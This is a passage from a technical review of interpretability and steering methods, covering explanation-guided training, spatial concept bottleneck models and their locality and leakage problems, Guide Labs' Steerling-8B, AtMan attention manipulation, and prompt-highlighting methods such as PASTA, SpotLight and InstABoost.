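Alignment was the most effective objective on its own. It worked less well with random masks, so the model learned something from the masks' locations. Invariance worked just as well with random masks, so its benefit is poor evidence that the model learned which objects to ignore.

The different task may explain why Alignment did so much better here than on the clothing images. The misleading cue was mostly in the question, so any pressure to use the relevant objects in the picture could help. UpDn also received each picture as about 15 boxes around objects, and guiding scores for 15 boxes may be easier than for thousands of pixels. LXMERT, a pretrained model, improved less, from 73.8% to 74.8%.

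Even in this study, better-looking explanations did not reliably indicate a better model. The full combination had the highest accuracy, but its explanations agreed less with the human markings than the unguided model's did. Across about four million predictions, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy when the explanation was unfaithful. When the explanation was highly faithful, predictions were right about 90% of the time if it was also highly plausible, and about 12.5% of the time if it was very implausible.

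Other recent results are mixed. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) reports that most graph neural networks performed near chance on a dataset with a shortcut and improved substantially with guided explanations. *CAMAL* (2026), which guides a model's attention with segmentation masks, mainly improved the attention maps and their faithfulness. Its effect on task performance was more modest and depended on the context.

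### Masks from physics

A human marking is only a guess about what a model should use, but in some fields this can be calculated from theory. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack from measurements of how a metal surface deforms. Ordinary networks often follow the crack's path, where the measurements contain errors. The researchers used equations for the stress around a crack tip to calculate where the heat map should be strong, and added a term like Alignment to the loss. As a control, they trained other networks to highlight the corners of the image.

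Ten networks were trained for each target. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marked exactly one connected area. The reliability values here come from an experiment with a very different specimen. The last column shows how long the network's output persists as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scoring ones, so lower values mean a more faithful map.

| Target for the heat map | Reliability | Faithfulness measure, before and after guidance |
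|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.60, unchanged |
| High-stress area, all or nothing | 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.36 |
| High-stress area, fading at the edges | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Two corners, fading | 0.85 | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The all-or-nothing stress target clearly helped and the corner targets did not, so the gain came from the physics, not just from extra training. But the fading target, which used the same physics and produced the most faithful maps, had the lowest reliability, with large differences between training runs. Reliability is also a limited measure, because a network can mark a single area in the wrong place. Talies and colleagues selected each network at its best point on the validation data, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic for every target.

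The experiment with corner targets comes close to a test proposed by Dembinsky and colleagues, which trains models towards deliberately uninformative regions to see how far an explanation can move away from the model's behaviour. The networks learned to highlight the corners, at least roughly, and still found crack tips in familiar data about as well as the unguided networks, but their maps became less faithful.

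## Raising or lowering a concept at one place in an image

Retraining a model to ignore a region affects every later prediction. A *concept bottleneck model* allows a smaller correction, because a user can change its intermediate results for one image without touching the weights. The model works in two stages:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The concept predictor $g$ scores a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and the label predictor $f$ computes the label from those scores alone. Since $f$ is usually a single linear layer, the user can calculate how much each concept contributed to the label. If $g$ scores "red wing" too low for a bird that has one, the user can raise the score and rerun $f$.

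Most concept bottleneck models give each concept one score for the whole image. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduced SALF-CBM, which instead gives each concept a coarse map of scores across the image.

SALF-CBM starts from an existing image classifier. A GPT language model lists visual features of each class, which gives 4,741 concepts for ImageNet after filtering. The training targets come from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The researchers lay a 7 by 7 grid over each training image, draw a red circle around one grid point at a time, and let CLIP compare the marked image with every concept. A linear layer then learns to turn the classifier's internal features at each grid point into concept values that follow CLIP's similarities. Finally, the model pools each map into a single number $c^*_m$ and computes the score of class $l$:

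$$z_l=\sum_m W_{ml}\,c^*_m+b_l$$

In the main version most of the weights $W_{ml}$ are zero, so only a few concepts count for each class.

### Querying and editing a region

The first tool, Explain Anything, lists the concepts the model has detected in a region. The user marks the region with a point, a box or an outline, and the tool adds up each concept's values inside it:

$$a(x,m\mid I)=\sum_{h,w} I_{hw}\,c_m(x)_{hw}$$

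The mask $I$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $c_m(x)_{hw}$ is the value of concept $m$ at position $(h,w)$. The concepts with the highest totals come first.

This ranking assumes that the values of different concepts are comparable, but the training loss doesn't ensure that. The loss is lower when a concept's values rise and fall across images in step with CLIP's similarities. Multiplying all of one concept's values by ten would leave the loss unchanged but make that concept's total ten times as large. This may be one reason why Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* that SALF-CBM cannot determine which concept is most likely to be present in a region.

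With the second tool, the user raises or lowers a concept inside the region and reruns the last layer:

$$c_m(x)\leftarrow c_m(x)+\beta I$$

A positive $\beta$ raises the concept and a negative one lowers it. If the model pools each map by averaging, and leaving aside any rescaling, the edit changes the class score by

$$\Delta z_l=W_{ml}\,\beta\,\frac{|I|}{49}$$

where $|I|$ is the number of marked grid cells. Raising a concept by 1 in four cells therefore raises its pooled value by about 0.08, whichever four cells they are. Raising "a flashing light" in the sky would have the same effect as raising it on a traffic light. The map can help the user decide what to edit, but under average pooling the edit itself is no more local than a small change to the concept's overall score.

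### A traffic light mistaken for a parking meter

Benou and Riklin Raviv demonstrate both tools on an ImageNet photograph of a traffic light that the model had classified as a parking meter. Explain Anything showed that the model had detected mainly sign-related concepts in the traffic light, and these had no weight for the correct class. They then raised two concepts that did have weight for that class, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", with $\beta=1$. Both moved into the region's top five concepts, and the prediction changed to "traffic light".

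The query gave a useful diagnosis. The correction is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew the right answer and chose concepts that count towards it, so the score for "traffic light" had to rise. They don't report how often such edits correct mistakes or spoil correct predictions.

The table compares SALF-CBM's accuracy with that of the original classifiers and an earlier concept model without maps. "Sparse" means the last layer uses only a few inputs per class.

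| Model | Last layer | Birds (CUB) | Scenes (Places365) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | Sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Label-free concept model | Sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| SALF-CBM | Sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Original classifier | Full | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| SALF-CBM | Full | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

The maps don't reduce accuracy much. Some of the differences are tiny, though, and the choice of grid and circle size alone changed SALF-CBM's ImageNet accuracy by about a percentage point.

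High accuracy is also possible if the concept names are wrong. The ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, has 2,048 features at its last convolutional layer, and SALF-CBM converts them into 4,741 concept values. A linear conversion into a longer list can keep all the information, so a last layer that uses all the concepts could in principle reproduce the original classifier, whatever the concepts are called. The sparse version is a better test of the names because it uses only a few concepts for each class.

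### What a value at one place depends on

A value stored at the traffic light's position may depend on pixels elsewhere. In networks like ResNet-50, each position in the last layers draws on most or all of the image. The training targets can also depend on pixels elsewhere, because CLIP processes the whole picture, including the area outside the red circle. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested their maps as outlines of objects, and 76.9% of pixels were correct, against 73.0% for the best of six other methods. This test measures where the maps are bright, but it doesn't show which pixels caused the brightness.

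Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested other concept models by changing the image. A model respects locality if a concept's score depends only on the part of the image that determines whether the concept is present. They blacked out either the relevant body part or an unrelated one in images from CUB, a collection of annotated photographs of 200 bird species, and measured the average change in the concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

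| Model | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free concept model | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

Hiding the right part made almost no more difference than hiding the wrong one. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a covered tail, presumably from the head or body. On photographs of everyday scenes, the standard model distinguished the two somewhat better, with a change of 0.144 for the right part and 0.095 for the wrong one.

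Correlated attributes explain part of this, since a bird's head often reveals its tail colour. So Raman and colleagues also generated pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. They searched for the change to the rest of the picture that most altered a concept's score. On average, the score changed by at least 0.4 for every model and by more than 0.9 for seven-layer networks, although all the models were perfectly accurate on ordinary pictures. This is a harsh test because the altered pictures can look like nothing in the training data. When the researchers only covered shapes, the standard model's scores changed much more for the relevant shape (0.500) than for an unrelated one (0.052), as they should.

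Raman and colleagues see promise in newer designs such as the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector and did better in the harsh test (0.72 against 1.00). But covering an unrelated shape changed its scores by 0.355, nearly as much as covering the right one (0.380), so it's hard to call the model an improvement. More varied combinations of concepts in the training data made scores more stable on realistic pictures.

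One remedy is to prevent each score from using distant pixels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, did this with a network that computes each score from one small patch. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the species from the concept scores. It was 72% accurate with scores from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 43% accurate with scores from the patch network. Classifiers that received the human annotations of each photograph reached at most 37.5%. Most of the information about the species that the ResNet-50 scores carried beyond the annotations had therefore come from outside the patches.

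Even the strictly local scores were often in the wrong place. The model used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The cause is probably the training labels. Researchers usually set these by majority vote, so all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, and about 18% of the labels differ from what the annotator recorded for the individual photograph. The model can then predict a tail concept from a patch of the head that identifies the species, even when the photograph doesn't show the tail.

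Other researchers have tried to train the maps to be local. Jeon and colleagues give CLIP cropped patches instead of circles, and train the model so that the regions influencing a concept match the patches that resemble it. They report better localisation than earlier label-free models. Three of their four localisation measures use Grad-CAM, which closely resembles the map they optimise in training. The fourth is more informative because it blacks out the concept's region and checks whether the score falls. Saralajew and colleagues report that label-free models kept 87% to 90% of the score in this test. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each concept to a fixed body part. This should keep a tail concept from using features stored at the head, but the features at the tail come from a transformer and may already contain information about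 the head.

### Information hidden in the scores

A concept score can also contain information unrelated to the concept it is named after, which researchers call *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male". Leakage differs from poor locality, since a score could depend only on a bird's wing and still encode the bird's species.

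Suppose a model scores "red wing" at 0.91 for every cardinal and 0.97 for every tanager. Both round to "yes", but the label predictor can tell the species apart by the second decimal. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as the information about the label $y$ that the exact scores $\hat c$ add to the yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c)$$

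$H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. If the two species are equally common, the yes-or-no concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. Leakage also makes edits unreliable. If a user sees a cardinal's red wing and correctly sets the score to 1, the prediction may change to "tanager".

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage using datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. Models using exact scores were still highly accurate, but rounding the scores lowered accuracy to about 0.5, where it should be. Rounding doesn't help when all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, because the full list of yes-or-no answers can then identify the species.

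A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image and bypassed its concepts. Not all leakage is harmful. Saralajew and colleagues accept that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage, but they want to know where the extra information comes from before calling it benign.

### Guide Labs' language models

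The company Guide Labs uses a similar bottleneck for text. Its language model Steerling-8B writes by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it replaces the internal vector at each position with a sum just before the output layer:

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of a named concept and $K_i$ is its learned vector. The second sum covers unnamed concepts that the model discovers in training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports about 33,000 named and 100,000 discovered concepts. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

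To amplify a concept, the software adds its vector to the model's internal vectors at the masked positions. To suppress one, it subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of tokens the concept makes more likely. These edits apply to the text being generated, whereas attention-based steering can target chosen tokens in the prompt.

The model scores prompt tokens with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. Unlike grey squares, mask tokens appear in the training data, but the blends of mask and prompt tokens along the path do not. None of the report's four interpretability metrics tests these scores.

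A language model evaluated the steering by rating the generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed a requested concept and on its quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
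| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength, so Guide Labs added training with steering to the next stage. This improved the ratings for both concept expression and text quality, but the combined score only matched prompting's earlier score. An earlier company post, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), concluded from 2,000 samples that steering did not seriously reduce quality, but it compared steered text only with unsteered text.

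Guide Labs also measured the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts, which was 87.6% after the further training. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which have no human-written names, so it isn't the share a person could understand. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage as well. If the concept "sports" also encoded gender, its contribution would be numerically correct, but its name wouldn't fully describe what it encodes.

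In June 2026 the company opened Clarity, a chat platform based on Steerling-8B, to invited users. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) show how a user can click on part of an answer to see its concepts and amplify or suppress any of them. In one demonstration, amplifying "Marine Sea Life" added fish to an answer about African animals. Plant and Guo acknowledge that a different prompt can often have the same effect as amplification, and they present suppression as the greater advantage.

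Plant and Guo illustrate suppression with a description of a computer scientist that presented the scientist as a man by default. After the user suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", the text became gender-neutral, and they conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One reworded description is very little evidence for that. A model can avoid gendered words and still rate men's applications higher. One could check for this by changing only the names on otherwise identical applications.

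Clarity also displays training passages that resemble the answer. The February announcement said the model could trace its output to the training data that "drove" it, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the passages are similar to the answer, and explicitly not that training on them influenced it. At launch, Clarity didn't show which parts of a prompt had influenced an answer, but Plant and Guo promised that feature for the following months.

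## AtMan, one change to attention that explains and steers

AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", uses a single operation to score the tokens of a prompt and to steer the model's text, whereas Steerling-8B scores tokens with integrated gradients and steers with a different technique. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) weaken a transformer's attention to one token at a time and record how much worse the model then predicts a given output. A user can also weaken attention to a token to steer the model away from it, or strengthen attention to steer the model towards it. Some other methods can only emphasise text. The team came from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German company Aleph Alpha, which offers the method in its software.

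### Weakening one token at a time

AtMan changes the attention scores before the softmax function turns them into weights. To suppress token $t$, it multiplies the score between every token $i$ and $t$ by the same factor, in every head of every layer:

$$\tilde s_{it}=(1-f)\,s_{it}$$

A value of $f$ between 0 and 1 suppresses the token, and a value below 0 amplifies it. Deiseroth and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.9 for explanations, which leaves a tenth of each attention score. The region score of token $t$ is the rise in the loss on a target text:

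$$\text{score}_t=L_t-L,\qquad L=-\log p(\text{target})$$

$L$ is the loss in an ordinary run and $L_t$ the loss with $t$ suppressed. A prompt of $n$ tokens therefore takes $n+1$ runs. A negative score means that suppressing the token made the target more likely.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". Without suppression, the loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" gives a score of 14.2, the highest of any token, so the probability of "fries" falls below one in a million.

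Because scoring and steering use the same edit, this score also predicts what happens to "fries" when a user suppresses "burgers" with $f=0.9$. Finding the effect of amplification or a milder suppression takes a separate run for each. In the paper's steering example, a prompt mentions both soccer and math, and suppressing one of the words shifts the continuation away from that topic, while amplifying it shifts the continuation towards it. The benchmarks test only the explanations, so they don't show how often steering works or how it affects the quality of the text.

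AtMan is closer to occlusion than to an influence function, the tool Koh and Liang used to trace errors to training examples. It weakens attention to part of the input, where occlusion would cover that part with a grey square. Deiseroth and colleagues present their score as an approximation of an influence function, which is confusing because suppressing a word in the prompt doesn't show what the model would have learned without it. They also argue that AtMan avoids the unfamiliar inputs that occlusion creates, since it leaves the input unchanged. But the model was never trained with altered attention scores either, so its internal state may be just as unfamiliar.

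### When suppression increases attention

Suppression with $f=0.9$ multiplies a token's attention score by 0.1, which raises the score if it is negative. Suppose attention is split between two tokens, one of which has a score of 0. If the other token's score is 2, suppression lowers it to 0.2, and the token's attention weight falls from 0.88 to 0.55. If its score is −2, suppression raises it to −0.2, and the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.45. Amplification with $f=-1$ doubles the score, so −2 becomes −4 and the weight drops from 0.12 to 0.02 instead of rising.

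The paper's formula also applies to negative scores. In a head that had been giving the token little attention, "suppression" therefore increases that attention. If the loss then rises, the region score can't show whether the cause was less attention to the token in some heads or more in others.

Besides the problem with the sign, AtMan's result depends on the attention scores themselves, while softmax depends only on the differences between them. If there are only two tokens and one scores 2 higher than the other, softmax always gives it a weight of 0.88, but AtMan's result can still vary with the two scores.

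| Token's score | Rival's score | Weight before | Weight after suppression with $f=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Aleph Alpha's product uses a different rule by default. It adds the logarithm of a control factor to the attention score, according to *Explanation*, the reference page for the company's explanation service. Adding log 0.1 (about −2.3) divides the token's share relative to every other token by ten, whatever the sign of its score. An alternative setting first subtracts the lowest attention score, so that none is negative, and then multiplies by the factor. (The formula on the page has an extra minus sign, apparently a typo.) The table compares the rules when the other token has a score of 0, assuming that the alternative setting shifts both tokens' scores.

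| Rule, leaving a factor of 0.1 | Weight of a token scoring 2 | Weight of a token scoring −2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Multiply, as in the paper | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Add the logarithm, the product's default | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Subtract the lowest score, then multiply | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Only the logarithm reliably suppresses the token. The researchers had also considered this rule and found it more natural for factors chosen by hand, but it didn't perform best when combined with their treatment of similar tokens. Anyone using the released research code should check which rule it applies before interpreting a score.

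### Why similar image patches go together

As with occlusion, suppressing one token at a time can give low scores to two tokens that carry the same information. This is especially likely with images. MAGMA, the main image-and-text model in the study, represents a picture as 144 tokens, and a panda covers many of them. Suppressing the token for one patch of fur hardly affects the prediction "panda", because the surrounding patches still show a panda.

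AtMan therefore suppresses a patch together with those that resemble it. It measures resemblance by the cosine similarity of the vectors that represent the patches at the model's input. If patch $k$ has a similarity $c_{tk}$ of at least 0.7 to the chosen patch $t$, AtMan multiplies its attention scores by

$$1-f\,c_{tk}$$

and it leaves all other patches alone. With $f=0.9$, the chosen patch keeps a tenth of its scores, a patch with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28%, and one with a similarity of 0.69 keeps everything. AtMan calculates the similarities once and uses them in every layer.

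This makes the heat maps much more coherent, and the researchers found that their image results depended on it. But each patch's score reflects the effect of a group of patches. If ten patches of fur are similar, each gets roughly the score of the whole panda, and adding the ten scores would count the same effect about ten times. The heat map also can't show whether the model used all ten patches or only two of them.

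Similar patches aren't always redundant, and the method can also miss redundant cues that look different. For example, the word "panda" in a caption could support the same answer as the fur without resembling it closely enough to pass the threshold. Both cues could then get low scores.

### Agreement with human annotations

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on text and images. For text, they ran the language model GPT-J on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions with answers marked in a paragraph. A good explanation had to highlight the marked answer. For images, they asked the six-billion-parameter version of MAGMA to complete "This is a picture of" for 27,871 photographs from OpenImages, and compared the maps with outlines that people had drawn around the objects.

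They measured precision as the share of the total score that falls on the marked region. They compared AtMan with methods including integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, the input gradient multiplied by the input, and a method by Hila Chefer and colleagues that combines gradients with attention weights.

| Method | Precision on SQuAD | Precision on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.5% | 60.5% |
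| Input × gradient | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | 55.2% |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 72.7% | 58.3% |
| AtMan | 73.7% | 65.5% |

AtMan did best in both tests, but it led by only one point on SQuAD. Its lead there was larger (81.8% against 77.5%) in the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Chefer and colleagues' method was slightly better on recall, which measures how strongly a map highlights the marked region compared with the map's highest score.

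The image results look less impressive beside a simple baseline. The marked objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would have a precision of about 56%. AtMan beat this baseline by less than ten percentage points, and Grad-CAM fell slightly below it. On SQuAD, the same baseline would reach only about 2%, because answers averaged 3.4 tokens in a context of about 153.

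Both benchmarks compare the scores with human annotations, so they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The researchers chose questions that only required finding information, hoping to separate the quality of the explanation from the model's own interpretation. This makes it more likely that the model used the marked text but doesn't guarantee it, because GPT-J may have learned the answer to a question about a famous person during training.

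The researchers also chose $f$ and the similarity threshold for the best precision and recall. They rejected masking tokens completely because it matched the annotations less well. A setting chosen this way could make the maps look better without making them more faithful. Suppressing similar patches together probably has this effect too, since it spreads scores over patches that look alike, which often belong to the same object.

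AtMan's precision on OpenImages fell slightly in larger models, from 65.5% in the six-billion-parameter MAGMA to 64.8% with 13 billion parameters and 63.6% with 30 billion. Recall also fell, from 15.7% to 13.6%, although the larger models generally answered questions about images somewhat better. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that explanations become more complex as models grow, and don't expect agreement with human annotations to improve with size. Alternatively, larger models may use the background more, in which case a faithful map should match the annotated outlines less well. The benchmark can't distinguish such a map from a worse explanation.

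AtMan works on more than one architecture. On BLIP, which processes the image in a separate network, it reached a precision of 64.6%, although the researchers applied it only to the image network.

### Less memory, more time

Methods that use gradients must store the model's intermediate results for the backward pass. Chefer and colleagues' method needed more than twice the memory of an ordinary run, so it failed on an 80-gigabyte graphics card for larger models and longer inputs. AtMan needed about as much memory as an ordinary run and fitted on the same card with a model of about 34 billion parameters. The image example in Aleph Alpha's released code, *AtMan*, runs on a single RTX 3090, a consumer card, while the gradient methods need an A100, a much more expensive data-centre card.

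AtMan needs almost no extra memory, but it does need extra computation, so the abstract's phrase "at almost no extra cost" is true only of memory. Explaining a text of 1,024 tokens takes more than a thousand runs of the model. Explaining a whole picture took between one and three seconds of computing time, roughly ten times as long as with Chefer and colleagues' method. The runs don't depend on one another, so a company with idle machines can do them in parallel to get the result sooner, but the total computation stays the same.

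A user can reduce the computation by suppressing whole sentences or paragraphs instead of single tokens. In one demonstration, the researchers divided a contract of about 500 tokens into about 50 pieces and asked the model which country the contract was based on. AtMan highlighted the passage about the laws of Michigan, using about 50 runs. A highlighted sentence is also easier to read than scattered parts of words.

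Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, confirmed both findings with a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, which summarised news articles of up to 3,936 tokens. AtMan added 1% to peak memory but cut the average speed, including explanation time, from 7.46 to 1.66 tokens per second. The true slowdown is probably larger, because the average leaves out articles that took too long or caused errors.

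### A test of faithfulness

Lan and colleagues also tested AtMan on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0. They first checked how highly each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They then tested faithfulness by hiding up to 20% of the context from the model's attention, starting once with the lowest-scoring tokens and once with the highest. The last column gives the difference between these two runs in how closely the model's new answers matched its original ones, and higher is better.

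| Method | Ranking of the answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information might flow. MACS, which Lan and colleagues introduced, identifies tokens that receive strong attention in most layers. AttnLRP passes shares of the output backwards through the model to the input.

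AtMan's faithfulness was only slightly better than chance. Lan and colleagues were independent of Aleph Alpha, but they had their own method to promote, and their ranking test favours it. The test counts only the best map from methods that produce a new one for every generated token, while AtMan had a single map for the whole answer. The faithfulness test doesn't have this problem, because it averages each method's maps over the answer.

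Several other things could explain the weak result. The test hid many tokens completely, while AtMan had weakened them one at a time, so its scores may have missed redundant passages. Lan and colleagues also had to adapt the code to a model for which nobody had tuned $f$. Negative attention scores may have contributed too. AtMan's scores can still correctly measure the effect of its own edit, but in this test they poorly predicted the effect of hiding a larger part of the context.

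An earlier comparison had a similar result. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues (2024) report that their method was more faithful than the alternatives on several language and vision models. Those alternatives included AtMan, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Here too, the developers of a competing method ran the test. AttnLRP needs a backward pass, and it added 33% to memory use in Lan and colleagues' experiments, so AtMan may still be the practical choice when memory is limited.

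### The product in 2026

Aleph Alpha still documents AtMan as a feature of its software. In September 2026 it signed a binding agreement to merge with the Canadian company Cohere, subject to regulatory approval, according to the companies' announcement, *Cohere und Aleph Alpha unterzeichnen Vereinbarung* (2026). cash.ch's *Aleph Alpha* describes the merger as in effect a takeover by Cohere.

For steering, the user marks part of a prompt and sets a control factor. A factor of 1 changes nothing, lower values suppress the marked part, and higher values amplify it. The default of 0.1 for explanations corresponds to $f=0.9$ in the paper. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* gives the example of Lucas, who likes soccer and basketball. The model predicts that he will play soccer today, but with "soccer" suppressed it predicts basketball. Aleph Alpha's Python software reference, *aleph_alpha_client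 package*, documents that users can also mark a rectangle in an image. If the marked area covers only half of an image token, a factor of 2 becomes 1.5 by default.

For explanations, the user can choose to score tokens, words, sentences or paragraphs. Otherwise, the software picks the size that gives about 30 scores. It can divide an image into 144, 36 or 9 tiles, or treat it as a single region. By default, it doesn't suppress similar tokens together. An explanation with 144 tiles and default settings may therefore miss an object that covers many tiles, which is the problem Deiseroth and colleagues had solved. Because of this and the different rule for changing attention, the benchmark results in the paper don't necessarily apply to the product.

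An optional setting rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The most influential region then gets a 1 even if suppressing it hardly changed the prediction, and a negative score can become positive. Users who want to know whether the prompt mattered at all need the original scores.

Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* shows why the sign of a score matters. For the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is", the model continues with "cheese", and "French" contributes most. When the prompt describes a French programmer, the model answers "pizza". An older version of *Explainability* gives "French" a score of 1.214 in the first case and −1.025 in the second. "French" still had the largest effect of any word in the second case, but it made "pizza" less likely. From a heat map that showed only the size of the scores, a reader could wrongly conclude that the model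 answered "pizza" because the person was French.

The company also recommends the scores for detecting hallucinations, which it describes as plausible completions with made-up, irrelevant or incorrect information. In its example, the context describes how Romulus and Remus founded Rome on April 21, 753 BC. Asked which country Rome is in, the model answers "Italy" and the context scores −0.181, so Aleph Alpha concludes that the answer is a hallucination. Asked in which month Rome was founded, the model answers "April" and the context scores 0.85, which the company takes as a sign that the answer isn't a hallucination.

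But "Italy" is correct. The low score suggests that the model answered from its training, which can produce right answers as well as wrong ones. A high score doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, since a model that misread the date would also depend on the context. The scores may help a company that requires every answer to come from its own documents, but someone still has to check the answer against the text.

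## Highlighting part of a prompt

A chatbot may ignore one sentence of a long prompt, such as an instruction about format or a fact that contradicts its training. AtMan lets a user amplify the sentence by multiplying its attention scores, but this can reduce attention where the scores are negative. Several methods published since 2023 avoid this problem. In these methods, the user marks a span of the prompt, typically with asterisks. The software records which tokens are marked, removes the markers, and makes the model rely more on those tokens as it generates text.

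Leaving the asterisks in the prompt is simpler, but it doesn't always help. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) asked the language model LLaMA-7B to name a person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format. The model produced valid JSON in 60% of cases when the instruction was unmarked and in 19% when asterisks surrounded it. Newer models handle asterisks much better.

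### Four ways to raise a span's share

Suppose that in one attention head, a token gives the highlighted span a share $p$ of its attention. If a method multiplies the span's weights by $r$ relative to everything else, the new share is

$$p'=\frac{rp}{rp+1-p}$$

Three of the methods fit this formula and differ in how they set $r$. PASTA, from Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the weight of every token outside the span by 0.01 and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so $r$ is 100. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which sets a target share $t$ and uses $r=t/p$ wherever the span has less than $t$. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds a constant $B$ to the span's attention scores, so $r=e^B$. PASTA acts only in selected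 heads, while SpotLight and InstABoost act in every head of every layer.

If the span has 10% of the attention, PASTA raises its share to $0.1/(0.1+0.01\times0.9)$, or about 92%. Adding ln 5 to its scores, as InstABoost might, raises it to $0.5/(0.5+0.9)$, or about 36%. The table includes two other starting shares.

| Method | Share starts at 1% | Share starts at 10% | Share starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
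| PASTA | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| InstABoost, $r=5$ | 5% | 36% | 77% |

SpotLight falls short of its target share because increasing the span's weights also increases the total. To raise a span's share from 10% to 30%, for example, it multiplies the span's weights by 3, but reaching 30% would take a factor of 3.86. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that the new share always lies between $t/(1+t)$ and $t$, where $t$ is the target share.

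The methods differ most in heads that initially put 1% of their attention on the span. Such a head may serve another purpose, such as processing the user's question. SpotLight multiplies the span's weights there by 30, while InstABoost leaves the head almost unchanged. This is why Guardieiro and colleagues think InstABoost can work without selecting specific heads.

SEKA, from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, changes the key vectors of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any attention scores. In its simplest form, the edit and its effect on the score are

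$$k'=k+gPk,\qquad s'=\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}+g\,\frac{q\cdot Pk}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

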